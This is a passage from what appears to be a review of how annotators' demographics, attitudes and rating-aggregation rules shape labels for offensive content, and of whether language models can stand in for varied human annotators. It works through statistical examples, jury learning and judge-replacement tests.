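As the calculation predicts, profiles reduced the error for groups but did not improve accuracy for individuals. The calculation does not explain the even larger gains for the whole population, because in a population split equally between the two groups, a shift of +8.5 points in one cancels a shift of −8.5 in the other, and the overall average can be predicted without knowing anyone's group.

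Wang and colleagues suggest that profiles make the models less likely to assume a consensus. When they asked the models directly what share of the public would find a text offensive, the text-only version estimated less than 10% for 37% of the texts, and the versions with profiles did so for about 26%. The actual share was below 10% for 17% of the texts.

Part of the gain may also come from how the models choose their answers. The trained models always choose the most likely output, so the text-only version gives the same answer for every annotator of a text and predicts a flag rate of either 0% or 100%. If 40% of people flag the text, a prediction of 0% has a squared error of 0.16. If adding profiles changed the answer to "offensive" for a random 30% of the annotators, the error would fall to 0.01, even though the profiles had not helped to identify who was offended.

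Accuracy in predicting the population's majority answer is less vulnerable to this problem, and it improved much less. It rose from 0.673 to 0.690 for the instructed models and from 0.684 to 0.686 for the trained ones. Giving the models shuffled profiles, the control used in the 2023 study, would show how much of the reduction in squared error depends on real information about groups.

Other results suggest that the models have some such information. With written reasoning, their predicted shifts matched the groups' general tendencies better than those of the other two versions. They were much worse at predicting when a group would depart from its usual tendency on a particular text. Only the instructed models with written reasoning predicted the direction correctly significantly more often than chance, and by less than 4 percentage points. In one case, a model correctly predicted that a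 Canadian would take offence at a post attacking Canadians, but its explanation also included the suggestion that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offensive language, which is an ecological fallacy when applied to one woman.

### Effects that depend on the text

An annotator's trait may affect the labels for some texts and not others. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for such effects in datasets of harmful language, using models with a term for each annotator's general strictness and one for each text. Pei and Jurgens had left out the annotator term when they found racial and age gaps in POPQUORN. When Maurer and colleagues included it, none of the annotators' traits had a clear effect of its own on the offensiveness ratings, and the same was true in the hate speech data from Kennedy and colleagues.

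In POPQUORN, the effects of age and gender clearly depended on the text. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings, and men and women responded differently to texts that named people. Hu and Collier's regression could not detect such effects.

Maurer and colleagues may have missed real general effects, because their method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero. That makes sense when testing up to 5,264 possible effects. The patterns also varied considerably between datasets, so the age result needs to be tested on new annotators before anyone uses it to decide whom to recruit.

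### Recruiting by demographics, attitudes or ratings

Recruiting by demographics makes sense for estimating how groups or a whole public would respond. In the worked example, a pool drawn entirely from one group would misjudge the public's flag rate by 8.5 points, however many people it contained. But one person from each group is not enough to represent them. The two would give the same answer about half the time, and in another 16% of cases only the person from the less easily offended group would flag the text. Reliably detecting the 17-point gap between the groups on a single text takes about 130 people per group, according to the earlier power calculation.

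Attitudes are more closely related to the judgement than demographics are, and Hu and Collier recommend recording them. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, racist beliefs accounted for about 26% of the variation between people in how offensive they found anti-Black posts, far more than race or gender did. That figure is based on each person's average rating of five posts on one topic, and averaging had already removed some of the unexplained variation. In the same project's other study, which covered several kinds of post, attitudes and demographics together explained only 4.5% of the variation in single ratings. Attitudes that match the topic are therefore likely to be better predictors than demographics, but they also predict individual ratings poorly.

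Even attitudes that match the topic of the text do not always predict how people label it. *Whose Values?* (2025) had people identify which of 19 personal values, such as achievement or security, social media posts expressed. How strongly raters held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post, but only for eight of the 19. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) considers past experiences and relationships as well as attitudes. These could distinguish people with identical demographics, but experiences and relationships are harder to collect and more intrusive to ask about.

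People's past ratings are the best guide to how they will rate in future. In the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, identification numbers were more useful to the model than demographics because they let it learn from each person's earlier answers. A developer who wants a range of views could have candidates rate the same set of texts, then choose people whose answers differ. The set should include some repeated texts to help identify careless raters, whose answers will also differ from everyone else's. This method is useful for finding readings that a narrow pool would miss, but not for estimating public opinion, because the rate at which a panel chosen for disagreement flags texts doesn't represent any population.

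## How the make-up of the pool changes labels and models

Most labels come from a handful of people drawn from a larger pool, so a small group's view can disappear even when the group largely agrees. Suppose a fifth of the pool belongs to a group whose members flag a certain text 80% of the time, while everyone else flags it 30% of the time. A randomly chosen annotator then flags it with probability

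0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

The chance that at least three of five random annotators flag it is

10(0.4)³(0.6)² + 5(0.4)⁴(0.6) + (0.4)⁵ = 0.32

If nobody on the panel belongs to the group, 0.3 replaces 0.4 in the formula and the chance falls to 0.16. If everybody does, the chance rises to 0.94. The text, the instructions and the voting rule are the same in all three cases.

| Group members on a panel of five | Share of random panels | Chance that the label is "offensive" |
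|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.72 |
| 4 or 5 | Under 1% | 0.87 |

A third of the panels contain nobody from the group, and about three-quarters contain one member at most. Larger random panels are worse for the group. The chance of an "offensive" label drops to 0.15 with 25 annotators and about 0.02 with 101, because the share who flag the text settles at 40%, below half. Raising the group's share of the pool has the opposite effect. If the group makes up a share s of the pool, the overall flag rate is 0.3 + 0.5s, which passes 50% once s is above 0.4.

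### Five rules for combining ratings

A developer who has ratings from the whole pool still has to decide what a model should learn from them. Five possible rules treat the example differently:

| Rule | Result for the example | Whose view counts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not offensive | Every annotator's equally, so each group's in proportion to its share of the pool |
| Soft label | 0.4 offensive | The same, but the size of the minority stays visible |
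| One label per group | Offensive for the group, not offensive for the rest | The majority's within each group |
| Flag if any group flags | Offensive | Any group's that objects, however small |
| Chosen jury | Depends on the seats | That of the people the developer selects |

Majority voting favours the largest group in the annotator pool, if its members mostly agree. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) calculated that 74% of the raters in the toxicity survey by Kumar and colleagues were white, so white raters would usually prevail there when opinion divided by race. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, argues more broadly that majority voting typically imposes a Western, white and male perspective, but whose perspective prevails depends on who is in the pool.

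Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that two posts containing the same phrase can get opposite labels, because a small panel's majority depends on who is on it.

The soft label of 0.4 shows what share of annotators object but not who they are. It would also be 0.4 if 40% of each group flagged the text. A moderation system must still either remove the text or leave it up, and a cut-off of 0.5 gives the same decision as a majority vote.

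Storing one label per group shows where groups disagree, but it assumes that each group has a single opinion. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model built on that assumption, in which each group has one true label for each text. An annotator either gives that label or, at a personal error rate, answers without regard to it. The model estimates the labels and the error rates together. It can detect that the group as a whole disagrees with the majority, but it would count the labels from the 20% of members who sincerely see no offence in the example text as errors.

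The team tested NUTMEG on simulated data much like the running example, with 150 annotators, a 20% minority and five ratings for each of 500 texts. As the share of texts that divided the groups rose, majority voting and four other methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. The test was favourable to NUTMEG because the simulated members of each group disagreed with one another only by mistake.

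The simulations are more useful as a guide to how many ratings a small group needs. Five ratings per text were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's labels when the minority made up 30% of the pool, but even 15 were too few when it made up 10%. Much of the difference comes from texts that nobody in the minority rates, which would be 21% of texts if 15 annotators were drawn at random from the pool with a 10% minority.

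Ivey and colleagues then trained models on the politeness and offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN. Group labels from NUTMEG improved predictions of each group's politeness ratings but did not significantly improve predictions for offensiveness. This fits the analysis by Maurer and colleagues, who found no clear general effect of any annotator trait on the same offensiveness ratings, since group labels can preserve only differences that exist.

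*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes a version of the fourth rule. The researchers represented each demographic group's safety labels as a set of rules. They found that most groups had rules that picked out texts the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. Adding those rules to a model of the majority's labels makes a text count as harmful if any group flags it.

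This protects small groups but causes more false alarms. Suppose 20% of the people in every group would flag a harmless text, and three members of each group decide by majority vote. Any one group flags the text about 10% of the time, but at least one of ten groups does so 67% of the time. The added rules can also raise a text's predicted harm but never lower it. If most annotators flag a friendly phrase in African American English, it stays flagged even if speakers of the dialect do not flag it.

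With a jury, the developer sets the weights directly. A majority of jurors flag the example text in 53% of random juries if the group has six of the 12 seats, but in only 39% if it has five. The developer cannot tell from the ratings which number of seats is right. A researcher who wants to know how the public reacts has a good reason to seat groups in proportion to their numbers. A platform that wants to protect the people a text attacks has a reason to give them more seats, but it then has to justify the number it picks.

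### Predicting each annotator separately

A developer can postpone choosing a rule by training a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new text. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. An ensemble uses a separate model for each annotator. A multi-label model processes the text once and has an output for each annotator. A multi-task model also shares the part that processes the text, but has a separate final layer for each annotator.

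They used the Gab posts that 18 research assistants had labelled for hate speech. To score each design, they took a majority vote of the predicted ratings and compared it with the majority vote of the real ones:

| Model | F1 score | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.573 | 20.5 |
| Ensemble | 0.535 | 158.4 |
| Multi-label | 0.569 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task | 0.595 | 22.3 |

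The multi-task model predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained on that label, with little extra computing time. The ensemble did worst, probably because some annotators had rated too few posts to train a separate model on their labels.

Sparse ratings were also a problem in GoEmotions, which has 82 annotators. The multi-task model beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. When the researchers left out the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 ratings, the multi-task model beat the ordinary one on four, though most of the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. Leaving out annotators with few ratings is risky if they belong to groups that the pool already under-represents.

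Predicting several ratings also shows where people are likely to disagree. On the Gab posts, the variance of the predicted ratings matched real disagreement better than two standard measures of a model's confidence. This variance, which cannot exceed 0.25, averaged 0.049 when the multi-task model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it did not. A platform could therefore send high-variance posts to human moderators.

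Predicting each person's answer separately does not give a minority more influence if a majority vote still decides the label. Suppose the pool in the running example has 100 people and the model correctly predicts each person's more likely answer. It predicts that the 20 group members will flag the text and the other 80 will not, so the label is always "not offensive". Random panels of five would have flagged it 32% of the time.

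Belay and colleagues reduce the number of outputs by grouping annotators who tend to agree. They calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators over the texts both have rated, then use a standard clustering method to sort people into a few groups, usually three. Each group's majority answer becomes one label, and the model learns to predict every group's label. Unlike NUTMEG, the method needs no demographic data, only a code identifying each annotator.

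They tested it on sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in 18 languages. They used clustering on the 15 datasets that had more annotators in total than ratings per text. The multi-task version averaged an F1 score of 64 out of 100 on these datasets, compared with 57 for the version with one output per annotator and 53 for a model trained on majority labels.

Some of that gain comes from failed training runs. A model that labelled every text in the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data "negative" would score about 24, and the model trained on majority labels scored 23.5. The majority-label models for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also scored almost exactly what always predicting the most common label would score. Without these three datasets, the averages are 64, 61 and 58, so clustering still scores highest, but by a smaller margin.

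The scores also measure how well the majority's label is predicted, not how well other labels are preserved. If the minority in the running example formed one of three clusters, it would have a third of the votes instead of a fifth, and would still lose two to one. Clusters also get equal votes even when their sizes differ greatly. In the Pidgin data, one cluster supplied 9,736 labels and another 1,266.

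### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues built a system that lets the developer decide whose predicted ratings count. It predicts the toxicity rating, from 0 to 4, that a particular annotator would give a comment, much as other software predicts which films a viewer will like. The system was trained on the survey by Kumar and colleagues, and it bases each prediction on the comment's text, the annotator's identity and the groups the annotator belongs to.

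The developer first specifies a jury, such as six women and six men divided evenly among four racial groups. The system fills the seats with matching annotators chosen at random from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the new comment, and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this for 100 juries and returns the median verdict. It also shows how much the verdicts varied, so the developer can see when the result depends on which members of a group were chosen.

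The allocation of jury seats can depend on the comment, so a developer could reserve half of them for women whenever a comment mentions #MeToo. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the jury's decision. In the running example, replacing one of the group's six jurors with someone from outside the group would reverse it.

On new comments, the system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone, was off by 0.90. For Black annotators, the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, the largest improvement the team reported for any racial group. A version given each annotator's groups but not their identity had an error of 0.81, so about two-thirds of the overall improvement came from information about individuals. This is in line with the results of Orlikowski and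 colleagues.

The team then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed the designs of 16. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. The juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Annotators disagreed more about those comments (46.4% of pairs) than about the rest (37.2%).

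The 13.6% does not isolate the effect of who was on the jury, because the two systems also predict ratings in different ways. Running the jury system with seats allocated in the same proportions as the dataset would separate the two effects.

Jury learning requires developers to state whose judgments count, but their choice can still be unfair. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer could select racist jurors or exclude the people a comment attacks, and that a company could use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy. They recommend publishing the composition of each jury. The word "jury" may also suggest more participation than there is. The jurors never read or discuss the comment. A model predicts how they would label it, and its predictions can be wrong.

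### Predicting what the targeted group would say

A developer choosing a jury may not recognise whom a comment attacks. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) raise this objection in *When the Majority is Wrong* and automate the choice. One part of their system predicts which group a text targets. Another predicts how an annotator would rate the text, using a written description of that person's demographics and answers to a survey about online content. Together, the two parts estimate how offensive members of the targeted group would find the text. If the text in the running example attacked the group, the system would use only the predicted ratings of its members, who make up one-fifth of the pool.

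The team also used the survey by Kumar and colleagues. Compared with a model given no information about the annotators, their system reduced the average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59 points, and in predicting individual members' ratings from 0.89 to 0.73. Identifying the targeted group was a weak point. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the system named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least one of them 81% of the time, so for about a fifth of comments it would rely on the views of the wrong people or of nobody.

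The system may also have learned to recognise individual annotators, a problem that Orlikowski and colleagues later identified in models that use demographics. Fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of demographic and survey answers were shared by more than one annotator, and the same annotators could appear in both the training and test data.

Across all annotators, the error in predicting individual ratings was 0.88 from the text alone and 0.69 with full descriptions of the annotators. A simpler version, which used only a person's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem, had an error of 0.79. An average of 31 people shared each possible combination of those three answers, so about half of the improvement does not depend on nearly unique descriptions. The result also means that developers could ask annotators fewer intrusive questions.

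Fleisig and colleagues warn against assuming that all members of a group agree, and say that predictions should not replace recruiting those members. They suggest using the system to find texts that need more ratings from a particular community or a decision by a person. That use seems right, because a wrong prediction would then waste some annotators' time but not decide what stays online.

### Training models on one group's ratings

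Some researchers have trained separate models on different groups' ratings to see whether the models behave differently. In the study of YouTube comments on LGBTQ+ news, Pofcher and colleagues trained three copies of the language model Llama 3, one each on labels from Democrats, Republicans and independents. Each copy then labelled 150,000 new comments.

The Democratic and independent models agreed most, with a kappa of 0.67. The kappa between the Republican model and each of the others was 0.57. All three figures are higher than those for the human annotators, probably because training on thousands of labels smooths out some of each person's inconsistency. The models disagreed, for example, on a comment that praised transgender soldiers and called the ban on their service "BS". The Republican model labelled it negative towards LGBTQ people, while the other two labelled it positive.

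The result shows that the source of the labels can change a model's decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the Republican model learned a distinct Republican view. Pandita and colleagues found, on other data, that Republicans often disagree with one another. Inconsistent labels make a model less reliable, so it would agree less with any other model. A fairer comparison would be to train copies of the model on randomly chosen labels that are equally inconsistent.

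In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether different groups' ratings change how a chatbot writes. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany each to rate five answers to prompts about gender. They then fine-tuned (further trained) seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the fine-tuned models' answers.

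Models trained on women's ratings produced answers that scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those from models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher on the same measure than models trained on Black participants' ratings. These differences were statistically significant but small.

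The scores do not show which group's ratings produced the better chatbot. Black participants had found the original answers more emotionally aware than white participants had, so training on their ratings may have changed the models less. GPT-4o-mini's judgments of emotional awareness may also be closer to some groups' judgments than to others'. A better test would have members of each group judge the answers of both models.

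Ali and colleagues also compared ways of combining all raters' toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity relative to the same models before fine-tuning.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | 24.2 |
| Average rating of each answer | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| One rater per answer | 14.6 |
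| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

The gap between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote is 8.4 points, larger than any difference between groups. The team concludes that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all, which weakens that explanation because averaging also hides who disagreed. Averaging worked much better than using one rater per answer, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from reducing random error. Requiring full agreement probably did worst because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, leaving little to train on.

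Lower toxicity is also a different goal from fair representation. A rule that ignored a minority entirely could still make a chatbot more polite, and it would be a success by this experiment's measure.

### Rankings of models

Developers also use human ratings to compare finished models, often by asking people which of two answers is better. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined 10,461 such comparisons between six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. To avoid breaking ties, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd's answer still differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these, and the two pools picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

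Some of this would happen even if the pools were identical. Suppose 70% of the people in both pools prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other. Among cases where two random pairs are each unanimous, the pairs would differ

2(0.7²)(0.3²) / (0.7² + 0.3²)² = 26%

of the time. The paper does not compare two pairs from the same pool, so the 23.6% measures how unstable the labels are but not how much of that instability comes from expertise.

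Despite these differences, the six models had the same ranking under the experts' labels and the crowd's labels. In a second dataset, with six other models, the ranking was also the same under labels from the dataset's designers and from a group of recruited experts, even though the two groups' majority answers differed on 30.5% of 246 comparisons. Averaging over many comparisons cancels most reversals, as long as they do not consistently favour one model.

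A ranking of six models is also hard to disturb because the gaps between models tend to be wide. In the first dataset, switching pools changed the difference between two models' win rates by an amount with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Two models 0.8 points apart therefore had a 38% chance of swapping places, and happened not to. Jha estimates how often at least one model would change places if more models were spread evenly over the same range:

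| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours (percentage points) | Chance that at least one changes places |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.9997 |

With ten models, each neighbouring pair has about a 20% chance of swapping places. If the nine pairs are independent, the chance of at least one swap is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 0.87, close to the figure in the table. The estimate for six models matches what resampling the real data gives, but the estimates for more models assume that the effect of switching pools stays the same size and is independent across models. Even a swap between two nearly equal models counts, so a chance close to 1 does not mean the best model is likely to lose its place.

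Many uses of ratings depend on individual labels, where reversals in opposite directions don't cancel out as they can in an average. One such use is checking whether an LLM judge, a language model that rates texts in place of people, agrees with humans. All three judges that Jha tested matched the crowd's majority label more often than the experts', by about 4 to 7 percentage points. A judge's reported accuracy therefore depends partly on whom the researchers hired to label the texts.

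## Language models in place of varied annotators

Language models rate texts more cheaply than people do, and a developer could use them in place of a varied pool of annotators in three ways. One model could give each text a single rating to represent everyone. One model could rate each text many times, prompted each time to answer as a different kind of person. Or several different models could each rate the text, as a panel. A varied pool provides both an overall verdict and a record of who disagrees with it, and so far models have been much better at providing the verdict than the record.

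### One judge for everyone

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared three OpenAI models that have since been replaced with 112 people who had rated every chatbot conversation in DICES-350. The study measured how well each person's and each model's yes-or-no answers correlated with the share of people who called a conversation unsafe. GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.59 when it wrote an analysis before rating, higher than about 81% of the people. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.51, close to that of the median person.

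Matching the average rating more closely than most individuals do is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging removes most individual variation and any consistent rater with moderate views would do well. Such a rater's labels also don't show how widely opinions vary.

GPT-4 also disagreed with the majority in consistent ways. It rated 27 conversations safe that most people called unsafe. In 17 of those, the user had asked for advice, for example on medicine or law, and received a harmless-looking answer. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that most people called safe, usually because the chatbot had made a biased remark or failed to condemn one. Asking GPT-4 again would probably repeat these differences instead of averaging them out.

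Movva and colleagues found no significant difference in how well GPT-4 matched ten groups defined by race and gender, but the groups were too small to rule out a difference. GPT-4 also failed to predict whether white raters or raters of another race would find a conversation more unsafe. That failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 20 to 30 people in each group, much of the measured gap on any one conversation is due to chance and can't be predicted.

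Newer models match people well when both follow written rules. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) replicated 14 political science tasks, such as identifying negative campaigning. They and 13 models labelled 100 texts for each task. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44.

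The models also disagreed with people mainly on texts that people disagreed about among themselves. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% when those two disagreed. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because if people are evenly split on a text, any answer matches the next person's only half the time, however easy the text is for the model.

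Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with a human label should not automatically count as the model's error. That is reasonable for tasks with a written codebook. But the three people in the study were all PhD students at Harvard, so it cannot show whether the models would agree with a varied public about what is offensive.

### The AltRA-Test

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, offer a way to decide whether a judge can replace a human rater on a particular task. They draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and pick three human ratings for each. They then make a second panel by swapping one of the three ratings for the judge's. If R_h is the alpha of the all-human panel and R_m is the alpha of the mixed one, they calculate

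R_m − R_h + 0.1(1 − R_h)

The last term allows a small loss of agreement, and the allowance is larger when people disagree more. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the samples when the whole procedure is repeated hundreds of times. In DICES-350, where human alpha is 0.20, the allowance is 0.08, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to about 0.12. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because in their simulations a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1.

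They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95, but that figure overstates their performance because each judge had several attempts. Every judge passed the test for restaurant star ratings, but none passed it for the hate speech data from Kennedy and colleagues, although people agreed fairly well there (an alpha of 0.53).

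A judge that faithfully follows a minority view will usually fail. Suppose a pool of ten people is split into two groups that disagree about a text, and each person gives their group's answer. In a panel of three, the judge is in two of the three pairs of ratings. The table shows the expected share of matching pairs.

| Larger and smaller group | Three people | Two people and a judge that follows the larger group | Two people and a judge that follows the smaller group |
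|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 80% | 87% | 33% |
| 7 and 3 | 53% | 64% | 38% |
| 5 and 5 | 44% | 48% | 48% |

When nine out of ten people share a view, a judge that sides with the tenth sharply lowers the panel's agreement, while a judge that ignores the tenth raises it and passes the test. Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, even when the judge that sided with the minority made fewer mistakes than the people did. They intended this result, because they designed the test to protect the judgement that annotators share. A pass is therefore no evidence that the judge represents smaller groups, which matters if, for example, researchers use the judge to map the political positions a model will express.

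Whether a language model can stand in for human annotators also depends on which annotators it is compared with. The model judges Jha tested agreed more with crowd workers than with experts, so the same model could pass when compared with crowd workers but fail when compared with experts.

Omar and colleagues suggest checking smaller groups by running the test separately on each group's ratings. Four models passed on DICES-350 as a whole, but only one, Google's Gemma 3 12B, passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three all narrowly failed among Latine raters.

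These failures may not mean that the models misjudge Latine views. Latine raters agreed with each other more than any other group did (an alpha of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for white raters), and a consistent rater is harder to replace. Omar and colleagues also kept the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded. None of them were Latine, so careless ratings could have made the test easier to pass in other groups. Even a judge with a 95% chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 only about half the time if the results were independent.

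Testing a language model judge by group requires at least three ratings per item from each group, so a developer needs a varied pool of people to find out whether the judge can replace them.

A second variant needs no group labels. It fails any judge that makes the panel noticeably more or less consistent. This would catch some judges that hide disagreement, but it cannot show whose view is missing. It also needs far more items. In simulations with 300 items, it passed only 52% of judges that were exactly as accurate as the people.

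### One model prompted as many people

Demographic prompting is an inexpensive way to try to recover the views that a single judge's labels leave out. A developer tells the model to answer as, say, a 60-year-old woman with a college degree, then repeats the request with other profiles. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) cites several studies in which such prompts often did no better than generic ones, including *Sociodemographic Prompting Is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments with LLMs* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025).

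Mehrotra and colleagues then tested eight newer models on offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN. The table shows how far, in percentage points, each model's estimates were from the average ratings of demographic groups. The last column shows the results when prompts included a few examples of real ratings.

| Model | Text only | Demographic prompt | Example ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
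| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 14.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.1 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.7 | 41.4 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9 | 64.3 | 21.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 34.1 |

Demographic prompts made six of the eight models worse, though on politeness they improved four and worsened four. Example ratings improved seven of the eight on offensiveness, probably because they showed the models how people use the scale. That information helps a model that rates everything too high more than a demographic profile does.

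*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* reports a similar result for older models. The researchers prompted two GPT-4o models and two Llama models with 56 profiles to label sexist tweets in English and Spanish. Adding the profiles lowered accuracy in six of eight comparisons and raised it in one. But the researchers measured accuracy against the majority label, so a model that correctly imitated a dissenting group would have scored lower.

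In the offensiveness study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, however, profiles reduced the error in predicting how often each group flagged text. Some of that improvement may have come from making the answers less uniform.

A language model can reflect a group's overall tendency and still misrepresent its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that language models used in place of human participants can misportray identity groups and flatten them, or hide the differences among their members. Suppose 80% of one group would flag a text as offensive, and 30% of everyone else would. A model that always gives the most likely answer for each profile would flag the text for every member of the group and for nobody else. It would omit the 20% of members who see no offence and widen the gap from 50 percentage points to 100. Adding more simulated members would not help, because they would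 all give the same answer.

Language models simulating experts can disagree with each other much less than the real experts do. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used records of two education experts labelling 825 messages from tutors by the kind of teaching each contained. The experts at first disagreed on 336 messages, or 41%. When the team gave GPT-4o a persona based on each expert's doctoral thesis, the two simulated experts disagreed on 110 messages, or 13%.

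The team also had pairs of simulated experts debate the messages that the real experts had labeled differently, starting from those labels. The debates reached the real experts' eventual joint decision 47.6% of the time with personas and 52.1% without, so the personas did not help predict how the two experts would settle a disagreement. The test was small, with only two experts on one project, and a thesis may be a poor guide to how its author labels tutoring.

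### Several different models

He and colleagues repeated the labelling with four models from three companies, using each expert's persona and no persona. Cohen's kappa was about 0.68 to 0.90 between labels from the same model under different personas, and about 0.48 to 0.64 between labels from different models with the same persona. Changing the model therefore changed the labels more than changing the persona did. They warn that this does not show what causes a model's particular pattern of labels. Some of the variation within each model may also be random, which repeating an identical prompt would reveal.

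Greater variation among models' labels does not necessarily bring them closer to human variation. Two models may disagree because one failed to follow the instructions, and neither answer necessarily reflects any group's views. Omar and colleagues similarly argue that when panels are chosen for their varied labels, variety alone does not distinguish a minority perspective from noise. To show that a panel of models can stand in for a varied pool of annotators, researchers would have to find that particular models agree with particular groups on new texts more often than when the group labels are shuffled.

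Disagreement between models is more useful for finding contested texts. Nakamura and colleagues measured it with

2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of models that answer "yes". The measure is 0 if all models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. On the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 when the three people were unanimous and 0.250 when they were not. For comparison, a text on which two of the 13 models dissent scores 0.26.

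The team also recruited 165 people online to label 20 texts per task, the 10 on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least. Their disagreement, by the same measure, was 0.14 higher on the texts where the models agreed least. This is the study's best evidence that models can identify texts that people disagree about, because the new raters had played no part in choosing the texts.

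Models can also miss a dispute between human annotators. If every model fails to detect a coded insult, they will all label the text harmless, and a developer who sends people only the texts that models label differently will never learn of the dispute. Sending people a random sample of the other texts as well would catch some of these cases.

People still have to settle the disputes that models find. He and colleagues had six models label 6,595 messages using an early set of instructions, then asked the experts to label some of the most contested ones and give their reasons. Another model used those labels and reasons to rewrite the instructions. Models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time with the new version, versus 57.8% with instructions that the experts had developed over six months. In an earlier trial, three automatic rewrites made without the experts' labels scored between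 48.7% and 51.5%, below the original instructions' 55.0%.

### Correcting model ratings with human ones

Mehrotra and colleagues propose using model ratings as a rough first estimate of each group's average and correcting it with a small number of human ratings. They call the method perspective-driven inference. In their tests they had 1,000 ratings for each task and pretended that they could afford only 200 of them:

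1. A language model rates every text.
2. The researchers collect 100 human ratings at random and record each rater's demographics.
3. They square the difference between each human rating and the model's, and train a second program to predict this error from the rater's demographics.
4. They collect the other 100 ratings in three batches, favouring groups for which the program predicts large errors. They retrain the program after each batch.
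5. They use the human ratings to correct the model's average for each group.

In its simplest form, the correction is

group average = M + (H_r − M_r)

M is the model's average rating for cases with no human rating. For cases with human ratings, H_r is the human average and M_r is the model's average. If M is 2.0, H_r is 1.6 and M_r is 2.1, the model rates 0.5 too high, so the corrected average is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The full method gives the model's ratings less weight when they predict human ratings poorly.

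Some groups' ratings are more likely to be selected, which would distort the averages if every rating counted equally. Each rating is therefore weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, so a rating with a 40% chance counts as 2.5 ratings and one with a 10% chance counts as 10.

For offensiveness, the errors in GPT-5.2's estimates for each age group, again in percentage points, were:

| Method | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50 and over | Average |
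|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only, example ratings | 8.0 | 10.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
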